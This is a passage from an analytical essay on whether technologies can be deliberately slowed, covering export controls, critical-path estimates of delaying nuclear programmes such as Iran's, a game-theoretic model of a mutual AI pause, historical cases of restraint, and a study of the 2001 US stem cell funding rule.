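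Sandberg notes that the general principles of nuclear weapons got out, but a bomb also requires difficult engineering and rare material, so governments could still restrict raw materials, processes and key components. An encryption program, however, is almost entirely knowledge, so anyone with the algorithm and an ordinary computer had everything they needed. Sandberg attributes the failure of export controls on encryption to the portability of code and the growth of trade on the Internet.

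These two cases support his first condition better than the others. Some governments have wanted nuclear weapons very badly, and no single body decides who may have them, so two of his three conditions for success are missing. The restrictions have nevertheless worked far better than the encryption controls did. The difference may be due to the infrastructure or to politics. Sandberg thinks the effort to stop nuclear weapons spreading has depended more on political pressure than on legal restrictions, and governments that abandoned weapons programmes may have had reasons unconnected with supply. The two cases differ in too many ways to tell these explanations apart. In both, somebody already had the capability, so they are evidence about how to delay its spread, but only indirect evidence about how to delay its first appearance.

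A more general weakness is that Sandberg drew the conditions from the same cases that they explain, so they were bound to fit fairly well. A proper test would need other technologies, scored on each condition by somebody who did not know how the ban turned out. The conditions can also be adjusted somewhat after the fact. Online gambling sites are cheap to run and have keen customers and many operators, so the American restriction on them should have failed, yet Sandberg counts it as one of the more successful. The reason seems to be that payments passed through banks and card companies, which do obey regulators. That explanation makes the case fit the conditions, but it means that they apply to particular inputs and not to a technology as a whole.

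When few people want a technology, it will probably stay rare after a ban, but that doesn't mean the ban delayed it. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of the cloned sheep Dolly, and Sandberg believes the restriction succeeded simply because so few people want the technology. If so, the ban may have delayed very little, as may also be true of the 1977 weather treaty.

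### The critical path

Once an assessor has found a point of control, they can estimate the delay it would cause with the critical-path method, which engineers use to plan large projects. Engineers list the remaining tasks, how long each takes and which must wait for others. The chain of dependent tasks that takes the longest is the critical path, and its duration is the shortest time in which the project can be finished. A task off the critical path has slack, which is how long it can be delayed without delaying the whole project.

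Suppose that a weapons project needs 36 months to build a plant and enrich uranium (that is, to raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction), and then 4 months to shape the metal. Warhead design takes 30 months and proceeds in parallel. Assembly takes 3 months after both are ready, so the project takes 36 + 4 + 3 = 43 months. Warhead design has 10 months of slack. Sabotage that delays the design by 8 months achieves nothing, and sabotage that delays it by 16 months delays the weapon by 6. A delay of 12 months at the plant delays the weapon by the full 12, unless the project has another source of enriched uranium. If a substitute route would take 42 months instead of 36, the delay is again only 6 months. When a brake blocks one step:

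delay = (the shorter of the time to restore the step and the extra time by the best substitute) − slack

If the result is negative, there is no delay. The formula assumes that the other tasks continue as planned, although managers usually respond to a delay by moving people to the task causing it.

*Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models this reasoning as a contest between a country that wants its first few weapons as soon as possible and an opponent who wants to delay them. It finds the actions that delay the project most within the opponent's limited resources, assuming that the country then finishes as fast as it can. An earlier thesis, Skroch's *How to optimally interdict a belligerent project to develop a nuclear weapon* (2004), includes alternative routes to key technical milestones and allows the country to speed up critical tasks. Because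 nobody knows the task times precisely in practice, *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2015) treats them as random and looks for the actions that most increase the project's expected duration. This helps when an analyst knows roughly how long each task takes, but it doesn't account for routes the analyst has left out.

The strikes on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 show how wide the uncertainty can be. Israel and the United States bombed enrichment plants whose locations and purpose were well known, yet within ten days official estimates of the setback ranged from a few months to "many years". An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at a few months, Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The agency found that the strikes had not destroyed the uranium stocks and had left some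 centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) intact, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel believes Iranian program set back 'several years'* (2025). Israel's atomic energy commission gave the estimate of "many years". On 2 July the Pentagon estimated one to two years, and its spokesman added "probably closer to two" (Al-Monitor, 2025). Israeli officials also expected about two years, despite their commission's statement, according to a CNN report cited in Ynet's *Attacks on Iran set back nuclear program by a year or two*.

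Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could resume enrichment in a "matter of months". The Israeli commission estimated the setback to Iran's ability to build weapons. A country can restart some centrifuges long before it has a bomb, so both could be right. The larger problem is the stock of some 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had already enriched to 60 per cent. The agency considers the total stock enough for ten bombs if enriched further, but it cannot verify where the material is. If Iran can reach it, most of the enrichment work is already done, and Iran might not have to rebuild the destroyed plants in full before making a bomb.

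Other American intelligence estimates imply a shorter setback than the Pentagon publicly claimed. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, May 2026) reports, citing its sources, that before the strikes analysts thought Iran could build a weapon in about three to six months, and that afterwards they estimated nine months to a year. That is a setback of three to nine months, much closer to the early leaked assessment than to two years. A second campaign began in February 2026, and two months later the estimate had not changed. The campaign was aimed mainly at conventional forces, and some analysts said that few major nuclear targets remained that could be destroyed easily and safely. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) still reported that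 Iran might have enough material for up to ten bombs.

The figures in the Reuters report rest on anonymous accounts and could also be too low. Israel had killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, and the former inspector David Albright told Reuters that this added significant uncertainty about whether Iran could build a working bomb. Know-how is hard to include in a chart of tasks because satellite images don't show how much of the dead scientists' knowledge their colleagues share. With inspections suspended, there was little evidence to correct the estimates. A critical-path estimate is therefore more useful for comparing places to intervene than for predicting a date.

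These figures describe how long Iran would need to build a weapon if it decided to, which is not the same as D, the delay defined earlier. In March 2025 American intelligence still judged that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. The strikes delayed nothing if Iran would never have built one, and D could even be negative if they persuaded its leaders to start, a possibility that Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) raises. Assessing the damage cannot show which of these happened. The strikes may also have made the next attempt to stop the work harder. In November 2026, Israel's government was worried about how quickly Iran was moving nuclear and military infrastructure underground, according to CBS News' *Trump says next move on Iran may not come until 2027*.

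### How rivals respond

Iran was trying to restore its own work, but when a country restrains itself, the assessor has to estimate how quickly others would take the lead. Scher and colleagues think a halt in the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries halted without enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up.

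Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a theoretical paper from November 2026, calculates such times for a pause in advanced AI. The follower makes progress through its own research and by copying the leader:

follower's speed = a + δ × G

Here a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. When the leader halts, copying at first closes the gap quickly, but it slows down as there is less left to copy. For constant a, the follower draws level after

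catch-up time = ln(1 + δ × G / a) / δ

A follower that is six months behind can therefore need more than six months to catch up. In Gan's main example it needs twelve, because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from copying. If it relied entirely on its own research, it would need only six, as Scher and colleagues also estimate. The value of a unilateral pause thus depends heavily on how much the follower copies. Gan derived the 81 per cent by fitting the model to a lead and a catch-up time proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than by measuring it.

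Gan then supposes that both countries agree to pause. If one secretly resumes, the other must find out and restart before it loses its position. Let w be the time available for this, in months, and m the intensity of monitoring, measured as the expected number of findings a month if there is something to find. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−m × w). In the example, each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A caught cheat ends up in the open race. Cheating does not pay if

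m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

Monitoring also costs 27 × m, and neither country will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding the race. So m can be at most 1.5 / 27 = 0.056, and the agreement works only while w is at least 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months.

The time available shrinks because computing power keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with the square root of computing power (an effort elasticity of one half). A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. One that waits a year needs 8.6 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.7. The gap in capability stays the same, but after month 18.9 the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries are willing to pay.

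| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

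Gan's condition is that cheating should not be worth the risk. At the lowest level of monitoring that meets this condition, cheating would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, even in months when the agreement works. That may not reassure a government that fears the consequences of a single success.

The figure of 18.9 months is an illustration, not a forecast. Gan says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and different values would change the date. When Gan replaces the assumed risks of catastrophe with those of the paper's own scenario, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The main example also holds the leader's opportunity to cheat fixed and assumes findings are true and public. Being overtaken counts as a decisive loss, though in the same scenario a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still reach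 the final milestone first.

The direction of the result is more robust than the date, and it applies outside AI. A country that suspends warhead design but continues to enrich uranium shortens the time it would need to build a warhead if it resumed design. In Gan's model, the catch-up time stops shrinking if the follower's research capacity stops growing. An assessor should therefore ask whether a restriction would stop only the final work or also the build-up of the resources that work needs. Stopping the build-up is harder, since the same materials and machines usually have peaceful uses.

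### Feasibility, will and unknown routes

An assessment of this kind can establish that the work could be slowed or stopped, because certain people have authority over an input it needs and replacing that input by a known route would take a certain time. It cannot establish that those people will act. Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but they also say that the political will does not exist. They expect it to appear once leaders understand the risk, though their analysis of chips and supply chains provides no evidence for that. Lack of will should still be counted separately from technical obstacles, because will can change much faster than the number of factories.

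An assessor also cannot list substitutes that nobody has thought of. Sandberg observes that people were lucky that nuclear weapons require rare substances and expensive, specialised plants. Before anyone understood chain reactions, there was no reason to assume that household ingredients would not work, and an assessor could not have known to watch uranium. Scher and colleagues face a similar difficulty. They expect that methods other than today's would probably need far less computing power and could defeat their agreement. Slowing a line of research also gives researchers a reason to look for such methods.

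A finding that control over supply will fail is therefore usually more secure than a finding that it will succeed. One cheap route that nobody can observe is enough to show that control will fail, whereas success depends on there being no such route. When the encryption controls began, people could already have concluded that they would fail, because code was plainly easy to copy. Confidence in a point of control has to come partly from other evidence, such as a record of capable people taking years to get round it.

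## What past cases of restraint show

One way to find out whether a line of research can be slowed is to collect technologies that people could have pursued but chose not to, work out why they held back, and ask whether the technology now in question is similar. People who want to know whether anyone could slow artificial intelligence have done most of this collecting so far, though nearly all of their cases come from other fields.

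### The collections

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, compiled the largest of the three main collections of cases. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes technologies that arrived late and others that people abandoned. The flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up a loom, appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for some five thousand years. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The abandoned projects include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", a Soviet forerunner of the Internet, and a 10-gigaton bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller. Maas also counts as abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. His longer list has about 160 candidates, though he says many need much more investigation.

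Many of these cases are weak evidence about deliberate attempts to slow a technology. Nobody was trying to hold back the flying shuttle, so, like Babbage's engine, it shows only that a useful invention can be delayed for a long time. The sawmills are more interesting, because the mere belief that they were banned was apparently enough to keep investors away.

Grace's list of valuable technologies slowed by concern about safety or ethics is shorter. It includes medical research, gene drives, fracking and human genetic modification. In medical research, she writes, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed some 500,000 people a year. She acknowledges that the list is rough. For example, it includes chemical weapons, but she notes that they may simply not be useful.

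The research group AI Impacts has the strictest rule for inclusion. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which some actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about harms that would not fall directly on that actor. A company that drops a product because it loses money doesn't qualify. By October 2023, the group had investigated three cases, which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* summarises:

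| Case | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition to the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local protest and accidents |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Boards take the blame for harm but get no credit for benefits |

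The project was far from finished. The guide for researching each case was still "forthcoming", and the group had not yet investigated other plausible cases on its list, including airships, chlorofluorocarbons and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

The vaccine case shows how hard it is to apply even a strict rule. In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a candidate vaccine and then deliberately infect them, rather than waiting for them to catch the disease by chance. Researchers have run such trials for dozens of diseases, but the first one for COVID-19 took place only after several vaccines had been approved by the usual route. AI Impacts (2023) estimates that faster challenge trials could have brought the vaccines forward by a few months. A study cited in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* estimates a gain of one to eight months, which would have saved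 between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. The higher estimate of life-years is exactly eight times the lower one, so the range seems to reflect only uncertainty about the number of months gained. *A bioethical case against using human challenge trials for COVID-19* (2021) argues that the trials might not have sped up vaccines at all, and points out that ordinary trials had already produced several at unprecedented speed.

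It is also unclear who resisted a temptation. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much by releasing a vaccine two months earlier, since demand was not changing that quickly. A company that defied regulators by infecting volunteers might not have survived. The public would have gained a great deal but was not making the decision. The document calls this uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason for doubting all three cases. It leaves open whether the temptation was worth closer to ten billion dollars or a trillion.

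### What distorts the count

Maas thinks the historical record makes restraint look rarer than it was. People remember dangerous weapons and failed arms treaties, while a design that nobody built becomes a footnote or leaves no record. Even when records survive, later readers may assume that the technology was never viable and that its developers would have raced to build it if they had thought it was.

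The opposite mistake is to count a technology as restrained when it was simply not good enough, as may have happened with early electric cars. Maas writes that they had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and dreamed of touring. A simpler explanation is that electric cars could not go far on a charge. Batteries that could compete with petrol on long journeys came only with lithium-ion cells, most of a century later.

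The two explanations overlap, since people associated electric cars with women partly because the cars suited short trips and needed no cranking. This image may also have discouraged investment in better batteries. But the battery was probably the main cause, because short range directly limited anyone who wanted to leave town, while the explanation based on image depends on several steps. Drivers who never left town would be the best people to study, because range hardly mattered to them. If they also switched to petrol, they had some other reason, though it could have been price rather than image. Neither explanation involves anyone trying to slow electric cars down.

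Weapons projects can also be hard to classify. Project Excalibur was an American plan to destroy missiles with X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions. Maas lists it among the projects that the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts does not include it in its list of resisted temptations, but in a separate list of other apparent failures to pursue a valuable technology. The group has not investigated the case, so the difference in classification may only reflect first impressions.

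An invented example shows how the two errors can combine. Suppose that inventors made 100 serious proposals in some year:

| | Proposals | Proposals with surviving records |
|---|---|---|
| Workable, and somebody built it | 30 | 27 |
| Workable, but a brake stopped it | 20 | 6 |
| Would never have worked | 50 | 15 |

Brakes stopped 20 of the 50 workable proposals, or 40 per cent. A historian who judges every surviving record correctly will find 6 out of 33, or 18 per cent. If the historian mistakes five of the failures for restraint, the figure rises to 11 out of 38, or 29 per cent. With twelve such mistakes it reaches 40 per cent, but only because the mistakes offset the missing records. Nobody knows the real size of either error, so Maas's argument alone is not enough to conclude that the true rate is higher than it looks.

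None of the collections shows how often restraint occurs, because the collectors looked for cases in which it had. Even if all 160 of Maas's candidates were genuine, they could be 160 out of 200 promising technologies or 160 out of 16,000. Sandberg's review does include bans that failed, but he chose his cases by hand.

Nuclear weapons programmes come closest to a complete count, because somebody tried to list them all. About ten states have built a bomb, so roughly 70 per cent of the 31 to 38 programmes listed as "undertaken or considered" ended without one. That description can cover anything from a few meetings to a working reactor, and including more half-hearted programmes makes restraint look more successful. The figure also mostly concerns the bomb's spread rather than its first appearance.

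Some famous bans may hardly have existed. People who argue that bans can last often mention the Ottoman ban on printing, which supposedly ended in 1727. Sandberg finds little evidence of a comprehensive ban and suspects that Europeans used the story to explain the empire's supposed backwardness. He has similar doubts about the Chinese bans on overseas trade between 1371 and 1727. The bans targeted pirates and rebels, and their purpose and strictness changed over the dynasties.

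One doubtful case can greatly distort the average delay. If nine bans each delayed a technology by five years and a tenth delayed one by 300, the average is 34.5 years. Without the tenth, it is five. Anyone who summarises historical delays should therefore use the median and check the oldest and longest cases first, such as the 250-year Japanese ban on firearms in Maas's list.

### How to get a rate

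A better study would start from proposals instead of outcomes. Researchers would take a source that somebody compiled before the results were known, such as a government's research plan or a survey of experts about future technology, and draw proposals from it at random. For each one, a coder (a person who turns documents into entries in a table) would fill in the same six fields:

| Field | What the coder records | Rule |
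|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Date and content | Somebody with money or expertise must have taken it seriously |
| Incentive | Expected net gain to the actor best placed to pursue it | Keep gains to the rest of society separate |
| Feasibility | The chance of success as experts then saw it | Use only documents from before the decision |
| Brake | Who tried to slow the work, how and why | Enter "none" if nobody meant to slow it |
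| Delay | Extra years until a stated capability | Enter "at least" if the capability has not arrived |
| Ending | Why the work resumed or stopped for good | List several causes if necessary |

The feasibility rule is meant to prevent hindsight bias. A coder who knows that nuclear aircraft never flew in service will be tempted to call them unworkable, so one person should code feasibility from the early documents and another should code the outcome. The delay field is the hardest to fill in, because no one can observe when the technology would have arrived without restraint. The coder needs a substitute for that date, and should record which one was used and its margin of error.

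The finished table would give two rates. The share of workable proposals that a brake delayed shows how common restraint is. The share of attempted brakes that caused a delay is more useful to someone deciding whether to try one. In the invented example, suppose people also tried and failed to stop 20 of the 30 technologies that somebody built. Restraint then affected 40 per cent of the workable proposals, but half of the 40 attempted brakes succeeded. Even with a perfect record of all 50 workable proposals, treating them as a random sample leaves a margin of about 14 percentage points on either side of the 40 per cent.

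Two people should code every case independently, since so much depends on judgement. A standard measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two coders who agree on 80 cases out of 100 will have agreed on some of them by chance. If each coder calls 30 per cent of cases restraint, chance alone would produce agreement on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58 per cent. Kappa is then 0.22 / 0.42, or 0.52, so they achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. AI Impacts' own cases suggest that real coders might do worse.

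### Geoengineering

The geoengineering case concerns stratospheric aerosol injection, the spraying of reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. AI Impacts dates the proposal to 1974. A generous coder, who tends to see restraint, might classify the case differently from a strict coder, who tends not to.

The two coders disagree first about the incentive. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. The generous coder uses the worldwide benefit. The strict coder counts only what a single actor could gain, which on the same estimates is on the order of $10 billion a year for a large country. Even that may be too high for the present. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that climate change has so far had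 only marginal effects on human societies. AI Impacts' summary of its three cases acknowledges that the lack of deployment is unsurprising, because the particles would act within months or years and warming is not yet very costly. A government that expects to need the technology in 2050 therefore loses little by waiting. But strategic motives could raise the incentive. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) argues that states and companies increasingly seem to be pursuing geoengineering to gain an edge over others.

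On feasibility, the generous coder can point to the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the planet by about 0.5°C for a few years. The eruption is good evidence that particles cool the Earth, but a coder who follows the rule cannot use it to judge a proposal from 1974. The strict coder can cite a May 2026 paper from the United Nations Environment Programme, which concluded, according to Church (2026) in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, that the science does not support the technique as a viable climate solution. Church, who campaigns against geoengineering, adds that nobody could test its effects without using it on a large scale for a long time. If that is right, supporters cannot claim that the technology would have worked, though it would be unfair to blame opponents for the missing proof.

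The main evidence that restraint slowed geoengineering research comes from the years before 2006. AI Impacts describes a taboo among scientists against publishing on the subject, with only one or two papers appearing a year. The chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year. This jump suggests that the taboo had held back work that people were ready to do. Concern about climate change also grew in those years, but that alone would hardly have increased the number of papers more than twentyfold in three years.

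Outdoor experiments met more organised resistance. In March 2023, AI Impacts reported that none were under way and that both attempts since 2010 had failed. LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* instead counts two small releases completed since 2008, in Russia and Britain, and others cancelled after opposition in Britain and Sweden. It also reports that the start-up Make Sunsets has released 213 balloons of sulphur dioxide, too little to measurably affect the climate, and that Mexico responded by banning deployment over its territory.

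Restraint on research has since weakened considerably. *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the British Parliament's science office, POST, puts worldwide research funding at about $340 million between 2007 and 2025. In 2025 alone, commercial and philanthropic funders provided more than $60 million. A British government agency will support five small outdoor experiments. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people met in Reykjavik in October 2026 for a summit on intervening in the climate, a subject that most scientists had avoided for decades. Restrictions on use may be tightening, though. Church reports that in April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment.

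The generous coder could therefore record a research delay of up to 32 years, from 1974 to 2006, and a deployment delay of at least 52 years. The strict coder might record a few years for research and zero for deployment, reasoning that no government has yet had a good reason to begin. The strict coder can also discount the fact that no lone actor has begun deployment. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the climate, so their inaction may only show that they lack the means. The evidence that restraint delayed research seems fairly strong, at least before 2006, but the evidence that it delayed deployment is weak.

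### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a workable technology, so feasibility causes less argument. Instead, the coding depends on the country. The table follows the account in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023):

| Country | Position in March 2023 | Did somebody intend to stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| France | About 70% of electricity from nuclear power | Protesters did, with little success |
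| United States | About 20%, but almost no construction begun after 1978 | Protesters did; the regulator's role is unclear |
| Germany | Last plants due to close in April 2023 | Yes, the government |
| Italy | No plants since 1990 | Yes, voters in 1987 and 2011 |

Germany is the clearest example of restraint, since the government openly decided to close working nuclear plants after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan and knew roughly how much value the country was giving up. The economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, cited by AI Impacts, found that closing half of the plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and saved $0.2 billion on waste and accident risk. Air pollution from the replacement power also caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year.

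It is less clear whether anyone meant to slow nuclear power in the United States. Reactors begun there in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts attributes this largely to safety rules that grew steadily stricter and sometimes changed while a plant was under construction. It does not know whether activists planned this result or the regulator had no reason to care if anyone built new plants. The answer depends on what individual officials wanted in the 1960s and 1970s. If nobody meant to slow nuclear power, the rules were not a case of deliberate restraint, even though they slowed it.

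The incentive to build nuclear plants also depends on which fuel they would replace. AI Impacts assumes that, under better rules, nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. Replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of America's electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours, would then save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 deaths. Replacing natural gas instead would save almost no money directly, but would still prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. A strict coder could plausibly say that cheap gas would have stopped most new plants in recent years anyway, but gas became cheap only long after the halt in construction began.

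A coder who counts all of this as restraint still has to decide what it delayed. Engineers were already generating electricity from fission in the 1950s, so restraint did not delay that capability. If it delayed anything, it delayed cheaper and better reactors. According to AI Impacts' summary, building costs at first followed an ordinary experience curve. From about 1970, regulation and protest reduced the number of plants and small-scale experiments, so engineers had fewer chances to learn. Costs then rose in most countries, but not in South Korea, where construction now costs about a quarter as much as in the United States. The difficulty of building large reactors therefore probably doesn't explain all of the American increase, and at least part of it was probably avoidable.

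Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms* that efforts to power artificial intelligence are undermining nuclear regulation. If many new plants are then built and costs soon start falling again, that would suggest that the rules were the main obstacle. If costs don't fall quickly, the rules may still have been the main obstacle, because manufacturers might need years to rebuild their skills.

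### How common restraint is

*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, by Jeffrey Heninger, who researched the three AI Impacts cases, makes the boldest case for optimism. He argues that it is normal for regulation to slow and then stop a frightening technology while the rest of society carries on. He thinks most of the historical evidence is for worldwide pauses of about 50 years. He also expects little innovation to move to other countries, because most of an industry's innovation happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation crushes such a cluster, it usually doesn't reappear abroad. For example, Russia and China approved COVID-19 vaccines earlier than Western countries did, but those vaccines were less effective.

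Heninger concedes that most technologies are not banned and that successful bans take a concerted effort, but he overstates some of his evidence. He writes that opposition has prevented even research on geoengineering, which the funding figures contradict. Nuclear power never paused worldwide, since France and South Korea kept building reactors; he is referring to a lack of new designs. His point about clusters is more persuasive because it explains why restricting a technology in one country might have worldwide effects, but he gives no measurements of how much work moved elsewhere.

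A sceptic would say that restraint is common only where there was little to gain or the technology worked poorly, and many of the cases fit this view. In 1995 governments banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and Sandberg notes that interest in them appears low. High costs helped to end the nuclear-powered aircraft. In the discussion of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, one commenter replied to Heninger that nuclear power was easier to regulate because its economic benefits were slow to arrive. Maas partly agrees with the sceptic. He thinks countries have found it easier to hold back on their own when a technology needed long development with an uncertain payoff and had no profitable uses along the way. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work or if the public disliked it.

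Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for sceptics of restraint, because the bomb works and many more countries could have built one than did. The sceptic can answer that sanctions, or the protection of an ally, made building one not worthwhile for them. But sanctions are themselves a form of restraint, and they work by reducing the incentive to build. If the sceptic measures the incentive after sanctions have reduced it, every successful restraint of this kind will look like a case in which the incentive was weak. The optimist can make a matching mistake by counting everything that nobody built as restraint. The coder therefore has to record the incentive as it stood before anyone applied a restraint.

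Deciding between the two views therefore requires cases where experts thought a technology was workable, a particular company or state expected to gain a lot from it, and somebody tried to stop it. None of the three AI Impacts cases clearly qualifies, because the benefits were spread too widely or the gain to any one actor was too uncertain. Countries that could have built nuclear weapons but never did would be evidence that restraint can work. The Soviet Union would be evidence against it, because it kept developing biological weapons after joining the treaty that banned them.

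## Measuring the effect of sudden restrictions

A historian who studies past restraint has to guess when a technology would have arrived without it. A sudden restriction can make that guess much more accurate if it affects one field of research but not a similar one, because the second field then shows roughly what would have happened to the first. Economists call this a natural experiment if the reason for the restriction had nothing to do with how either field was progressing.

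### Comparing two changes

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the restricted field with the change in the unrestricted one. In an invented example, a government restricts one of two fields, and an analyst counts the papers published in each field in the year before and the year after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted field | 100 | 90 |
| Unrestricted field | 80 | 120 |

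Papers in the restricted field fell by only 10, so the restriction looks mild. But the unrestricted field gained 40 papers over the same period. If the restricted field would otherwise have gained 40 as well, the restriction prevented 50 papers:

effect = (90 − 100) − (120 − 80) = −50

If both fields would have added the same number of papers, researchers in the restricted field would have published 140, so the shortfall is 36 per cent. An analyst who assumes equal percentage growth instead would expect 150 papers and a shortfall of 40 per cent. Nobody can check either assumption directly, but an analyst can check whether the two fields grew in step in earlier years. If the restricted field was already falling behind, the analyst will wrongly attribute the earlier decline to the restriction.

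Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, explain which restrictions suit this method. The restriction should come as a surprise, because researchers who see it coming change their plans early and distort the baseline. It should have a clear starting date and be narrow enough that the analyst can tell which papers it could have affected. The method also needs a comparison field that resembled the restricted one beforehand and experienced the same outside events, but was not affected by the restriction.

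A good comparison field is hard to find because the most similar field is often the one that displaced researchers move into. Suppose the unrestricted field grew from 80 papers to 120, but 20 of those 120 came from people who had left the restricted field. Without the restriction, the unrestricted field would have grown to only 100 papers, and the restricted field would have grown from 100 to 120. The restricted field actually produced 90, so the true loss is 30 papers. An analyst who expects the restricted field to match the other field's growth of 40 papers would predict 140 and report a loss of 50. This counts the 20 displaced papers twice, once as papers missing from the restricted field and again as growth it should have had.

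### The stem cell rule of 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, using money from the biotechnology company Geron because Congress had barred federal funds from research that destroys embryos. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) decided it could pay for research on cells that others had already extracted, and invited applications. The incoming administration of George W. Bush put the applications on hold.

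On 9 August 2001 President Bush announced a compromise that surprised many scientists. Federal money could support research on existing embryonic stem cell lines (cultures that keep renewing themselves, each grown from one embryo), but not the creation or study of new ones. The rule did not apply to private or state money. A laboratory that received federal money and also worked on unapproved lines had to keep that work physically and organisationally separate from its federally funded research.

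Furman and colleagues measured the effect by counting the later papers that cited 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells each year up to 2007. They took the core papers from an NIH report of June 2001, and anyone building on the original discoveries would almost have to cite at least one of them. For comparison, they chose RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that American scientists also pioneered in 1998. Laboratories rarely used both techniques, so few displaced researchers were likely to have moved from one to the other. The 51 core papers on RNA interference came from a list by Ambion, a company that sold supplies for the work.

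They also compared American stem cell research with foreign stem cell research, after allowing for the same comparison in RNA interference research. A worldwide boom in stem cell research should then cancel out, as should a general decline in America's share of science.

The abstract puts the American shortfall at 35 to 40 per cent. The main results give 41 per cent for 2002 to 2007 as a whole, but the yearly estimates vary a good deal:

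| Year | American shortfall |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 15% |
| 1999 | 36% |
| 2000 | 11% |
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002 | 58% |
| 2003 | 60% |
| 2004 | 33% |
| 2005 | 26% |
| 2006 | 34% |
| 2007 | 21% |

The figures for 1998 to 2000 and for 2007 are too imprecise to distinguish from zero by the usual standard. The shortfall was deepest from 2001 to 2003, and much of it had disappeared by 2007.

The 2001 figure is hard to attribute to the rule, which came in August. A project takes roughly six months to a year to reach publication, so most papers published that year must have begun before the rule. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the November 2000 election, and they accept that this uncertainty, rather than the rule itself, may have discouraged research. But even the election came too late to affect many papers published in early 2001. Some of the shortfall may therefore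 have had another cause, and the 36 per cent estimate for 1999, though imprecise, also suggests this.

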